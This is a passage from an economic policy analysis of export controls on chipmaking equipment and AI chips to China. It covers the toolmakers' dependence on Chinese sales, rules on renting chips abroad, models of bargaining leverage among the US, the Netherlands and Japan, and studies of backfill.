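The military effect is harder to estimate. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified its November 2026 rule by arguing that advanced AI could help an adversary develop weapons of mass destruction, conduct cyber-espionage and spread disinformation, but it did not estimate how far a chip shortage would reduce China's ability to do these things. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors, while a small cluster can run the finished model. Huawei's 2026 output would in theory be enough for several large training runs, and Beijing could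 give its armed forces priority, so commercial users would probably feel a shortage first.

In practice, the armed forces might struggle to use that much computing for one project. Epoch AI describes China's stock of chips as split among many developers and prone to defects, which makes large-scale training harder. A shortage could still do serious military harm if being a year or two behind is dangerous in itself, as it might be when rivals are racing to find flaws in each other's software.

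Chinese companies' spending shows that they want more computing than they can get at home. Tencent signed contracts worth $1.2 billion to use 15,000 Blackwell processors through a Japanese provider, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. That comes to $80,000 a processor, about twice Epoch AI's figure for the purchase price of Nvidia's B300. The contract price presumably includes electricity, buildings and other equipment, so the premium for the chips themselves is smaller.

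On balance, the evidence suggests that computing still limits Chinese developers at the frontier. Chatham House is mostly right about abilities that frontier systems have already surpassed. But the alternatives it proposes include checks on who uses powerful systems through the cloud and limits on the computing used for training, and those limits would do little if computing no longer mattered.

### Buying or renting chips instead

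China wants chipmaking machines mainly for the chips they make, so it loses less from a machine ban if it can buy the chips. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but in 2025 it agreed to allow sales of the H200, an older Nvidia processor, in return for a 25 percent charge. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculated in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that this kind of change would shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

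Large H200 sales could have made up for years of missing chipmaking machines. TrendForce reported a Council on Foreign Relations estimate that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China an amount of AI computing it couldn't produce itself in a year until at least 2028 or 2029. An H200 performs about as many calculations per second as an H100, so 3 million would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's output that year.

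In July 2026 the American official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. Each company reportedly had an American licence for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

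Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of these older chips in the third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, equivalent to a tenth of Huawei's computing output for the year.

Beijing had been refusing most H200 deliveries. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. The Institute for Progress describes the American argument for selling, which is that Nvidia's chips could take customers from Huawei and slow China's move to its own technology. Both governments seem to have understood this, which makes chips a poor offer in exchange for a concession. China could refuse the chips and still value computing highly, since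 its companies could still use American chips abroad.

Renting chips abroad has probably given China more computing power than buying H200s. American controls covered the sale of a chip but did not clearly apply when a foreign data centre rented it to a Chinese company, as IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* explains. Introl gives the example of INF Tech, a Chinese company that rented 2,300 Blackwell processors in Indonesia.

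The November 2026 rule on remote access is meant to stop this. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that will give companies headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The limit equals about 760 H100s, far less than INF Tech rented. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence. The Bureau exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose social media posts.

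Forecasts of the rule's effect on Nvidia give a rough idea of how much computing is at stake. The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in 2027, according to Technopolis News. At $40,000 a chip, the lower figure equals 1.1 million processors, though this is probably an overestimate because some of the revenue comes from networking equipment. If a third of those processors would have served Chinese customers, that third would have supplied more computing than all of Huawei's 2026 production.

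If the rule works, China loses its best substitute for making advanced chips, and the machines that make them become more valuable. US decisions on renting chips can therefore raise or lower Dutch and Japanese bargaining power even if neither government changes its own controls.

Enforcement will be difficult. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls depend on detecting diverted chips and forbidden cloud use but don't provide a way to do it. A Chinese customer could rent through a foreign company or split its work among several data centres. Under the rule, linked data centres are counted together, but officials would first have to discover the link.

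One advantage of rented computing as leverage is that a data centre can cut off a customer within hours. A chip China has bought keeps working for years, and a well-maintained scanner can keep making new chips for even longer. The Bureau will consider licences case by case, so Washington could allow renting again as part of a deal and withdraw permission if China broke the terms.

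## What the restrictions cost the jurisdiction that imposes them

The imposer's own loss from a cut-off, C, reduces the concession it can win from the target and gives the target a reason to doubt that the imposer would carry out the threat.

Let q be the probability that the imposer would carry out the cut-off if the talks failed, and suppose both sides agree on it. The target then expects to lose qL and the imposer qC, and an equal split gives:

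**x = q(L − C)/2**

With L = 100, C = 20 and q = 1, the concession is 40, as before. Doubling C, the imposer's cost, to 40 lowers the concession to 30. If the higher cost also makes the target think a cut-off is only 50% likely (q = 0.5), the concession falls to 15. In this example, the target's doubt reduces the concession by 15, more than the 10 lost directly to the higher cost.

### Making a costly threat believable

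Once the target has refused the demand, a cut-off costs the imposer C and wins it nothing in that dispute. A government that cared only about that dispute would back down, and the target would refuse if it knew this.

Repeated dealings can change this. Suppose that the two governments expect one dispute a year, that each dispute is worth 10 to the imposer as long as the target believes the imposer's threats, and that backing down once would destroy that belief. If the imposer discounts the future at 10 percent a year, an endless series of disputes is worth 100 today, so it should accept a loss of 20 to protect its reputation. If only two more disputes are likely, they are worth about 17, so it should back down.

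A threat is therefore less believable from a government that is about to leave office. It is also less believable when the target will soon have its own machines, because the imposer then has few future disputes in which a reputation for carrying out threats would help. Chinese progress on scanners weakens the Dutch position in this way even before any Chinese scanner works well.

A government's past behaviour can also make its threats credible, but chipmaking controls are weak evidence of this because the American and Dutch governments imposed them to deny China the technology. A government whose security benefit D exceeds the cost C needs no reputation to be believed. China has learned much less about whether either government would stop sales of tools it considers harmless just to punish China for refusing a demand.

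A government can also limit its own discretion by law, a tactic Thomas Schelling analysed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The MATCH Act would bind the US administration in this way. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that a mandate from Congress would limit the administration's flexibility and could complicate its talks with China. A law with no exceptions makes the cut-off certain, but negotiators cannot offer to ease it, so it is better suited to denying China equipment than to bargaining. A law that restricted sales unless China met a stated condition would suit bargaining better, provided that China trusted Washington to lift the restriction once China complied.

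Smaller threats need less commitment. An imposer could split a cut-off with C = 20 into ten steps that cost it 2 each. Even one future dispute worth 10 would then justify carrying out the next step. The American letters about two Hua Hong plants show that Washington can act on this scale. But gradual restrictions give the target time to stockpile and adapt.

### How much the toolmakers sell to China

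The companies' annual reports show how dependent they are on Chinese customers:

| Financial year | ASML | Applied Materials | Lam Research | KLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% | 28% | 31% | 29% |
| 2023 | 26% | 27% | 26% | 27% |
| 2024 | 36% | 37% | 42% | 43% |
| 2025 | 29% | 30% | 34% | 33% |

*China's share of total sales. ASML's year ends in December, Applied Materials' in October, and Lam's and KLA's in June.*

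At Tokyo Electron, China's share of sales rose from about a quarter in the year to March 2023 to more than 40 percent in each of the next two years.

Chipmaking equipment companies became more dependent on China after the October 2022 controls. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third, according to Caixin Global (2026). The threat of controls can temporarily increase sales for the imposing jurisdiction's companies when Chinese fabs stockpile equipment.

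Published figures for China's share of ASML's 2025 sales range from 27 to 33 percent. ASML's annual report (ASML, 2025) puts the share at 29.1 percent of total net sales, and its tax report gives the amount as €9.5 billion. The 33 percent in Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing* covers machines only. CSIS gives 27 percent without explaining the difference. ASML's own figure is the better one to use.

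The gap between the two ASML measures gives a rough estimate of what a servicing ban would cost. If China bought 33 percent of the machines, it spent about €8.1 billion on them. That leaves roughly €1.4 billion, or 4 percent of ASML's total sales, for servicing and upgrades.

In October 2025 ASML said it expected its Chinese sales to fall significantly in 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip ‘signficantly’ in 2026* (2025). China's share of ASML's sales did fall, but the amount has hardly changed. In January 2026 ASML expected total sales of €34 billion to €39 billion for the year, of which China's expected fifth would have been about €7.3 billion. By October it forecast €44 billion to €45 billion, which puts the same share at about €8.9 billion, 7 percent less than in 2025. 钛媒体's *阿斯麦CFO：2026年中国大陆市场销售额占比预计维持在20%左右，相比此前预期没有变化* (2026) reports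 that the extra Chinese demand came mainly from makers of logic chips.

Estimates of the sales ASML would lose under the MATCH Act come close to its total sales in China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. The research firm Bernstein estimates that a complete ban on immersion lithography for China could cost ASML 16 percent of its revenue, according to trend.at's *ASML besorgt über Verschärfung der US-Exportkontrollen* (2026). That is about €7.1 billion, based on ASML's revenue forecast for 2026.

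Lost sales overstate C, because a company doesn't pay for parts for machines it doesn't build. ASML expects a gross margin of about 56 percent in 2026. If its Chinese business earns the average margin, losing all of it would cost ASML about €5 billion a year in gross profit, before it found other buyers or cut overheads.

### What happened to American suppliers

The best evidence on how controls affect companies in the jurisdiction that imposes them comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) collected the dates on which the United States added Chinese organisations to the Entity List and two similar lists, then used a database of business relationships to find the American companies that had been selling to those organisations.

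One study measured how investors reacted to 250 listings between 2010 and 2022 that affected 156 American suppliers. Because shares often fall for unrelated reasons, it subtracted the return each share would normally have earned given movements in the wider market. ASML's shares, for example, fell 3.94 percent on the day of its record results in October 2026, but the main index of chip shares fell 4.06 percent (虎嗅网, *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼*, 2026).

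Over the 20 days after a listing, the suppliers' shares did 2.5 percent worse than expected. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and together they lost $130 billion.

Crosignani and colleagues measured sales and jobs from three years before a listing to three years after it, comparing each affected supplier with companies of similar size in the same industry that exported to China but not to listed customers. Relative to these companies, the affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent. Their operating profit fell by a quarter of its average. Banks also lent them less and charged them more. Their investment in buildings and equipment did not fall significantly, which suggests that they still expected to grow.

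The suppliers also did more than the law required. They ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, and formed 60 to 68 percent fewer new relationships in China. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared further controls, or that other customers would pass goods on to listed ones. A narrow control can therefore cost the jurisdiction that imposes it more than the banned sales. In the three years after a listing, the suppliers found no replacement customers at home or in allied countries.

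This is strong evidence that controls hurt the companies that lose customers, but it doesn't give a value of C for chipmaking equipment. The sample includes every kind of American supplier, and the $130 billion is a one-off fall in share values spread over twelve years of listings. The sales and jobs results also leave out 17 suppliers whose largest share-price fall came at a later listing. This may over-represent companies that suffered more, although the results were similar but noisier with those suppliers included.

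The finding on replacement customers should also be read with caution because it is based on the number of customers, not orders. ASML's two largest customers provided 38 percent of its sales in 2025, and it could sell one of them a scanner meant for China without gaining a new customer. Another limitation is that the data end in 2023, before the AI boom created a general shortage of machines.

Investors elsewhere share the loss. Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found in *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* that mutual funds holding the affected shares had lower and more volatile returns, and that their managers responded by selling shares in exporters to China.

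### Forecasts of lost revenue and research

Companies often argue that losing sales to China would leave them with too little money for research, so controls would eventually destroy the lead they protect. In 2020 the Boston Consulting Group made this case in a study for the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies. The study forecast that these companies would lose 16 percent of their revenue within three to five years if existing restrictions stayed in place, and 37 percent if the United States banned all chip sales to China, and that they would spend less on research as a result.

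The predicted decline did not happen. American companies still had about half of the world chip market in 2024, and their research spending rose from about $40 billion in 2019 to about $59 billion in 2023. But the larger forecast, which assumed a complete ban, remains untested because the United States never imposed one. Demand for AI chips would also have raised American sales whatever the controls did.

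A toolmaker's forecast of orders lost to export controls can be a poor guide to its total sales. Applied Materials said in late 2022 that the new rules could cost it about $2.5 billion in its next financial year, but its total sales rose that year. Its Chinese sales held steady at about $7.2 billion, then reached $10.1 billion in 2024 as Chinese makers of older chips bought more. The company may well have lost the advanced orders it had in mind.

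ASML offers a more direct test of the link between Chinese sales and research spending. Its sales in China fell by about €700 million in 2025, but ASML's *Financial performance* reports that its research spending rose by 9.2 percent to €4.7 billion. Growth elsewhere paid for the increase. ASML also returned €8.5 billion to shareholders that year, nearly as much as its sales in China, so it could have protected its research budget even in a worse year. A smaller company, or ASML in a long slump, would be less able to do so.

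### When someone else would buy the machine

The AI boom lowers C if a toolmaker can sell a machine meant for China to another customer. The yearly loss is then:

**C = margin × lost sales × (1 − share resold)**

ASML is in a good position to do this. It ended 2025 with orders worth €38.8 billion, more than a year's sales. Its contract liabilities, which are mostly customers' payments for work it has yet to do, rose from €3.4 billion to €9.3 billion during 2026. According to Gore-Langton's *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (2026), ASML planned to raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 percent in 2028. It now thinks this won't be enough. Some customers are already discussing orders for 2029 and 2030, according to 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026).

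Only some tools are in short supply. The 2027 expansion is for EUV and immersion DUV scanners. China can't buy EUV scanners, so there are no Chinese EUV orders to resell. Chinese orders for immersion scanners are the easiest to resell, because makers of advanced logic and memory chips use them too.

Older DUV models are harder to sell outside China. ASML's sales of these fell by about €1.4 billion in 2025, and its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, wrote that demand from makers of ordinary chips outside China remained weak. Demand has broadened since then, but most new fabs for older chips are still being built in China. A Chinese commentator, 邱 (2026), in *阿斯麦在中国销售额由40%降至14%，荷兰领导人真急了*, puts China's share of the new capacity for such chips in 2026 at 77 percent among fabs that use the largest standard wafers. If that is roughly right, few buyers elsewhere could absorb the tools.

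| What China would lose | Could the maker sell it elsewhere? |
|---|---|
| Immersion DUV scanners | Probably, until at least 2028 |
| Older DUV scanners | Only some of them |
| Etching and deposition tools for memory chips | Probably, while the memory shortage lasts |
| Tools of any kind set up for older chips | Only some of them |
| Servicing and upgrades | Partly, since engineers and parts can go to other fabs |

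*The entries for etching, deposition and older chips are inferences from demand for the chips they make.*

A supplier that can't service a Chinese fab's machines can't sell that maintenance contract to another customer, but customers elsewhere want more servicing than usual. ASML (2026) said in its interview on the second-quarter results that servicing and upgrades had brought in €300 million more than expected because customers wanted more output from the machines they already had.

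If a ban on immersion scanners cost ASML the €7.1 billion in annual sales implied by Bernstein's estimate, C would be about €4 billion a year at a 56 percent margin. If ASML sold 80 percent of those machines to other buyers, C would fall to about €0.8 billion.

That may be too optimistic, because the next customer in the queue would usually have bought a scanner later anyway. Everyone behind moves up, and ASML is one sale short when the queue runs out. If that takes three years and ASML discounts future income at 8 percent a year, the delay reduces its loss by only about a fifth in today's money. Resale removes the loss completely only if demand exceeds capacity for many years, or if the waiting customer would have given up. With orders for 2030 under discussion, resale probably reduces the loss by a large amount, but nobody can know until the boom ends.

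Either way, a ban on immersion scanners would hurt ASML least while the shortage lasts. Chinese officials can see this in the order figures, so the Dutch threat is also most believable then.

CSIS warns that the restrictions could raise prices for chip buyers. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC rely heavily on ASML's machines, and memory prices rose by about 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026. If a cut-off reduced Chinese output, American data-centre companies could pay even more. This is a good argument against a servicing ban, but a weaker one against a sales ban. If ASML can't build enough scanners to meet demand, it can sell the ones CXMT would have bought to memory makers in South Korea or the United States. World output would suffer mainly if those companies had no fab ready for them.

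### Suppliers, jobs and tax

When ASML loses sales in China, the Netherlands loses far more than any other country where the company operates. ASML's tax report for 2025 shows that its Chinese companies took in €9.5 billion from customers but made only €207 million in profit before tax. The Dutch companies, which own 95 percent of the group's patents and assemble most of its machines, made €10.2 billion in profit before tax, about 90 percent of the group's total.

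ASML paid €1.15 billion in Dutch income tax that year and another €1 billion in wage tax. If it had lost all its Chinese sales in 2025, without selling the machines elsewhere or cutting costs, its Dutch income tax would have fallen by about €750 million. This estimate assumes that the Chinese sales earned ASML's average margin, that nine tenths of the lost profit would have been earned in the Netherlands, and that this profit would have been taxed at about 16 percent, like ASML's other Dutch profits.

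The effect on jobs is harder to estimate. ASML employs 23,546 people in the Netherlands. In the New York Fed study, the percentage fall in employment was about three quarters of the percentage fall in revenue. If ASML followed the same pattern, losing a fifth of its sales would eliminate about 3,600 Dutch jobs. That is probably too high for 2026, because ASML has years of orders to fill and says that engineers with the right skills are scarce. Its staff numbers also depend on more than its orders. In January 2026, it announced that it would streamline its technology and IT departments despite record sales.

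ASML's 5,100 suppliers depend on how many machines it builds, wherever those machines go, so they lose nothing if ASML finds another buyer for a scanner. But if ASML builds fewer machines, some of the loss falls outside the Netherlands. The company has 8,317 employees in the United States, where it also runs its DUV light source business. An American law that stopped Dutch sales to China could therefore eliminate some American jobs.

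The Netherlands has much more at stake, relative to the size of its economy, than Japan or the United States. ASML's Chinese sales in 2025 equalled about 0.8 percent of Dutch GDP. Tokyo Electron's Chinese sales were about ¥1 trillion in the year to March 2025, less than 0.2 percent of Japanese GDP, although sales by Screen, Kokusai and other Japanese toolmakers would add to that. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA together sold China about $19 billion of equipment and services in their 2025 financial years, or 0.06 percent of American GDP. These figures are sales, so the actual losses would be smaller in all three countries.

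The United States can bear the cost of its own controls most easily, so its threats are the most believable. If the Dutch government stopped ASML's business in China, it would risk about thirteen times as much as the United States relative to the size of its economy, and much of the damage would fall on the region around Eindhoven.

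## When other suppliers fill the gap: the need for allied controls

The United States can stop its toolmakers' sales to China at little cost to its economy. But the ban does China little harm if a Japanese or Dutch company sells it the same kind of machine instead. Such replacement sales are usually called backfill. Where backfill is easy, a government that wants to threaten a cut-off needs its allies to join.

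### Sole makers and rival makers

A country that is the only maker of a tool every fab needs can stop Chinese production on its own. The Netherlands is close to this position with immersion scanners, and Japan with tracks. If several countries make competing versions of a tool, the control works only if all of them refuse to sell it.

Tools for etching insulators show what rivalry does to a threat, since nearly all of them come from Tokyo Electron or Lam Research. With Lin's market shares, σ = 5 and β = 1, the loss formula gives:

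| Who stops selling | Share of supply lost | Chip output lost |
|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 36% | 11% |
| Japan alone | 60% | 20% |
| Both | 96% | 55% |

The joint ban does far more damage than the two separate bans added together. Japan's cooperation with the United States would reduce Chinese output by a further 44 percentage points, which gives Japan a strong position in talks with both countries. As with the earlier estimates, the real losses would probably be higher in the first years.

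A tool with only one maker today can also attract rivals later. The United States imposed controls alone in October 2022, then reached an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan in January 2023. Soon afterwards, Gregory Allen argued in CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* that the main danger of acting alone had been that foreign rivals would emerge. The American rules listed 11 types of advanced tool that had no foreign substitute. Dutch and Japanese companies had stayed out of markets like these because they would have had to spend billions of dollars to take a small, unprofitable share from American incumbents. Once the American companies had to leave China, a newcomer could have had the Chinese market to itself, and might later have used the income to compete with them elsewhere.

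Allen thought China would probably need decades to replace the American equipment on its own, but that Dutch or Japanese help could have restored its supply in "as little as a year or two". He gave no calculation for either figure. A year or two is believable for tools that Tokyo Electron already makes. It seems much too short for the 11 types without a foreign substitute, because a company would have to develop the tool and then get it through testing in a fab. "Decades" may be too long for etching, where Chinese toolmakers have advanced fastest, though their tools may not match the best American ones.

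Officials and others with knowledge of the deal told CSIS that it restricted advanced lithography and also barred Dutch and Japanese companies from supplying replacements for American equipment. The ban on replacements has gaps. Japan controls only 23 types of equipment, and ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that ASML and Tokyo Electron can still service machines in advanced Chinese fabs where American companies may not.

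### Dividing the power to deny

The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a way to divide credit for a joint result among the members of a group. Each member's share is its average contribution over all the orders in which the members could join.

Suppose that the Netherlands alone makes lithography machines, that the United States and Japan make rival etching tools, and that China needs both kinds of tool. Denial then works if the Netherlands refuses to sell, or if the United States and Japan both refuse. The three governments can join the control in six different orders:

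| Order of joining | Government whose joining makes denial work |
|---|---|
| Netherlands, United States, Japan | Netherlands |
| Netherlands, Japan, United States | Netherlands |
| United States, Netherlands, Japan | Netherlands |
| Japan, Netherlands, United States | Netherlands |
| United States, Japan, Netherlands | Japan |
| Japan, United States, Netherlands | United States |

The Netherlands makes the difference in four orders out of six, so its share is 2/3. The United States and Japan each have 1/6.

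Bargaining also requires the power to restore supply, because China will make concessions only if it gets working fabs in return. It can get them only if the Netherlands and at least one of the other two agree to sell. Counting the six possible orders of agreement again gives the Netherlands a 2/3 share and the other two 1/6 each.

These shares measure how influence is divided among the suppliers, not how strong the control is. If all three countries made rival versions of a single tool, each would have a 1/3 share, and the control would fail as soon as one of them dropped out. The shares would also be 1/3 if each country were the sole maker of a different essential tool, but then the control would survive even if two of them dropped out.

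The example also overstates the Dutch share. American companies dominate physical vapour deposition and inspection, and Japanese companies dominate tracks. If China needed all of these suppliers, each country could deny it essential equipment without the others' help, and the Dutch share would fall from 2/3 to 1/3. Chinese progress in etching has the opposite effect. If a Chinese etcher could replace both the American and the Japanese ones, those two countries' shares in the example would fall to zero, and only the Dutch decision would matter.

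### If American law can stop Dutch sales

If the United States can legally stop ASML from selling to China, it can deny China the equipment alone by blocking the scanners. The Netherlands can still do so alone, because US law can forbid a Dutch sale but cannot force the Dutch government to license one. Whichever of the two joins first makes denial work, so each has a share of 1/2. Japan's share falls to zero because its decision about etchers no longer changes the result.

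American control over Dutch exports is uncertain, so the realistic case lies somewhere in between. The Shapley value allows a simple weighted average:

| Chance that US law would stop Dutch sales | Netherlands | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| 50% | 58% | 33% | 8% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The fall from 67 to 50 percent understates the Dutch government's loss. The Dutch could still threaten to cut China off, but they could no longer promise to resume sales without Washington's agreement. China would have little reason to offer them a concession for scanners that the United States could block the next day.

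The *MATCH Act* (2026), a draft bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would try to move the United States towards the bottom row. It calls for allied controls that prevent gaps and "ensure a level global playing field". Allies would have 150 days to match American controls before the United States extended the foreign direct product rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. ChinaTalk explains that if ASML or Tokyo Electron then broke the American rules, the United States could fine the company, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology.

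A legal claim over companies abroad is weaker than actual control of them, as ChinaTalk shows with a case from 1982. The Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments ordered the companies to continue, and Washington withdrew the sanctions a few months later. Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) reports that the Dutch government has already called the MATCH Act's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners.

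There are two reasons to expect more success this time. Washington issued the pipeline order with little consultation, but it has negotiated with The Hague and Tokyo over chip tools for years. European leaders also saw the pipeline as vital to their energy supply, whereas sales of chip tools to China matter mainly to a few companies. One of those companies is the Dutch firm ASML, however, so this comparison probably understates Dutch resistance. The probability of success still seems well below 100 percent.

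Congress has meanwhile narrowed the bill. According to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*, equipment suppliers opposed the original version, and a revised one dropped a China-wide ban on cryogenic etching tools, which work at very low temperatures, but kept the controls on immersion scanners. The bill now focuses mainly on the tool that Washington needs the fewest governments to help control.

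### What happened to other countries' exports

The United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan followed in the second half of 2023. Trade data from this period can show whether other countries sold more equipment to China after the American rules took effect.

In *Throwing sand in the chips*, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) studied monthly exports of chips and chipmaking goods from January 2017 to August 2024. Their data cover 32 customs categories and exports from the United States, the European Union and five Asian exporters. They measured how much exports of restricted products to China grew after each American rule. They then removed growth that also appeared in sales of the same products to other countries, or in sales of unrestricted products to China.

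| Exporter | Change in equipment exports to China |
|---|---|
| European Union | +139% |
| Singapore | +94% |
| Japan | +65% |
| South Korea | no significant change |
| Malaysia | no significant change |
| Taiwan | −38% |
| United States | no significant change |

Across the six exporters other than the United States, the average increase was 66 percent, or about $11.5 billion more than the yearly average before the controls. The effect was small at first and grew after about eight months.

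The estimate depends on the assumption that, without the controls, Chinese demand for restricted tools would have grown no faster than demand for the comparison products. That is doubtful, because China was building fabs with heavy state support and some of the comparison products are general goods such as pumps, fans or filters. Bonnet and colleagues could not fully adjust for changes in Chinese demand for each product, because the American rules also changed product by product. When they adjusted for demand within broader product groups, the estimated increase fell from 66 to 37 percent but remained statistically significant.

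*The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations* (Hayakawa, 2024), an earlier study, reached a different result for the Netherlands. It found that American exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell by 63 percent after October 2022. Dutch exports also fell, while the value of Japanese exports did not change significantly. These results are for a single customs category that includes scanners, etchers and deposition tools. Hayakawa, of the Japanese government-backed research institute IDE-JETRO, used a gravity model, the standard tool for comparing trade flows between pairs of countries. The monthly data covered 36 exporters and 190 importers from January 2018 to September 2023.

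#### Why the two studies differ

Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from how they treat Chinese demand. Hayakawa removed anything that changed China's purchases of a product from all suppliers in a given month, so his results show how a country did compared with China's other suppliers. Suppose a buying boom raises every other country's sales to China by 60 percent while American sales stay flat. The JRC method would show a 60 percent rise for the others and no change for the United States. Hayakawa's would show no change for the others and a 37.5 percent fall for the United States. This could explain why one study found a large American decline and the other found none.

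In Hayakawa's main estimate, the fall in Dutch exports after October 2022 was not statistically significant. It became significant only when he separated out the months from April 2023, when Chinese buyers rushed to order before the Dutch and Japanese controls began. With those months separated, Dutch exports were about 61 percent lower between October 2022 and March 2023. Adding his estimate for the rush puts them about 49 percent above their pre-October 2022 level from April 2023 onward. The same calculation gives an increase of about 47 percent for Japan.

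The two studies' findings are closer than their headlines suggest. The JRC data cover another year, including most of the surge, and the increase that Bonnet and colleagues found also began in mid-2023. Bonnet and colleagues also measured the European Union as a whole, so German and other European toolmakers affect their result.

Hayakawa's explanation for the Dutch fall is that Dutch machines contain more American technology than Japanese ones, so American rules covered more of them. This is possible, but Washington did not apply its zero threshold for American content to certain ASML scanners until October 2023. The ban on Americans supporting advanced Chinese fabs may also have delayed some deliveries. The average price of Dutch machines fell sharply while the number sold hardly changed, which could be partly chance, because a few deliveries of such expensive machines can move a monthly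 average.

#### How much of the increase was backfill

Neither study shows that foreign tools replaced American ones. An ASML scanner cannot do the work of a Lam etcher, so if scanners made up most of the European increase, little of it was backfill. Bonnet and colleagues think that Chinese companies were partly buying ahead of expected Dutch and Japanese controls. Backfill is more likely in the Japanese figures, since Tokyo Electron competes directly with American companies in several types of tool. Singapore's exports probably include machines from American-owned plants, because customs data record where a machine was shipped from, not who owns the factory.

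The evidence on total imports is stronger. China's equipment imports from all countries nearly doubled between December 2022 and December 2023, so American controls did not cause a general shortage of foreign equipment there. They may still have caused a shortage of particular tools at advanced fabs, but customs categories are too broad to show this.

### Allies that lose sales

American controls can also hurt other countries, and may have hurt South Korea's chip exports. Kim and Cho (2024), in *The Impact of US Export Controls on Korean Semiconductor Exports*, matched the American control list to Korean customs records from January 2018 to March 2024, which divide products more finely than international records. After October 2022, exports of the controlled chips to China and Hong Kong fell by 13.7 percent compared with their model's prediction. Memory exports fell by 31.9 percent. The average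 price of the memory chips fell by 34.6 percent while the quantity did not change significantly, which suggests that Korean companies shipped simpler chips.

Hayakawa also found a fall of about 31 percent in Korean memory exports after October 2022. This only partly confirms Kim and Cho's result, because they based their method on his. Bonnet and colleagues used a different method and found no significant change in Korea's chip exports to China. Korea's sales to China are also hard to compare with its sales elsewhere, because about 72 percent of its memory exports went to China and Hong Kong in 2022. Weak demand from Chinese phone and computer makers could look much like the effect of the controls.

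Joint controls cost some countries more than others. Sojun Park, a researcher at MIT, argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (2026) that the United States will struggle to keep its allies' cooperation unless it acknowledges and offsets these costs.

How much an ally can ask for in return for joining a ban depends on who acts first. Suppose American companies earn 6 a year from Chinese orders for etching tools, and Japanese companies earn 3. If both countries impose a ban together, Japan gives up 3. If the United States acts first, Japanese companies could take over the American orders and earn up to 9, so Japan would give up as much as 9 by joining. CSIS writes that Washington moved first partly to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs it was unwilling to bear itself. That may have won goodwill, but it also increased what Japan could ask for wherever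 Japanese companies made rival tools.

China can also make offers to supplier countries. When several countries make rival tools, China needs to win over only one of them, while Washington needs all of them to cooperate. China would have to win over every country to keep its fabs supplied if each were the sole maker of an essential tool. Compensation therefore strengthens a control most when it goes to makers of rival tools. An ally that sees a benefit to its own security in denying China the technology will need less compensation.

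Allies could be compensated with market access instead of cash. *South Korea Should Choose Friends Over Foes for Semiconductor Production* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation in Washington, suggests that joining the controls could give South Korea better access to allied markets, which would gradually make up for lost exports to China. But new markets take time to develop, and the companies that gain may not be the ones that lost sales. The Netherlands needs less compensation while the AI boom lets ASML sell scanners meant for China to other customers, but it will need more when ASML's order backlog shrinks.

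The Senate version of the MATCH Act emphasizes "positive incentives" for allies more than the House version does, but ChinaTalk finds the two identical in substance. Washington's conduct may matter as much as any incentive. Park notes that disputes within the Trump administration over selling Nvidia chips to China have cast doubt on American policy. An ally has less reason to give up its toolmakers' sales to China if it expects Washington to approve American chip sales there.

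## Whether the Netherlands and the EU can use ASML against Washington

The United States needs ASML's machines too. Nvidia designs its AI processors in California, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan using EUV scanners, which only ASML sells. If the Dutch government could credibly threaten to withhold those scanners, it might get Washington to drop its demands over China or to give Europe something else it wants.

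### The argument for an EUV ban

A blog post, *The EU could hold AI capabilities development hostage if they wanted to*, makes the boldest version of this case. It describes a chain of four companies with no backup for any of them. Zeiss in Germany makes the optics for EUV scanners, ASML builds the scanners, TSMC makes the chips and Nvidia designs them. Two of the four are in the EU. The post argues that by banning exports of the scanners and the optics, the EU could gradually bring AI chip production to a halt. This argument needs four premises:

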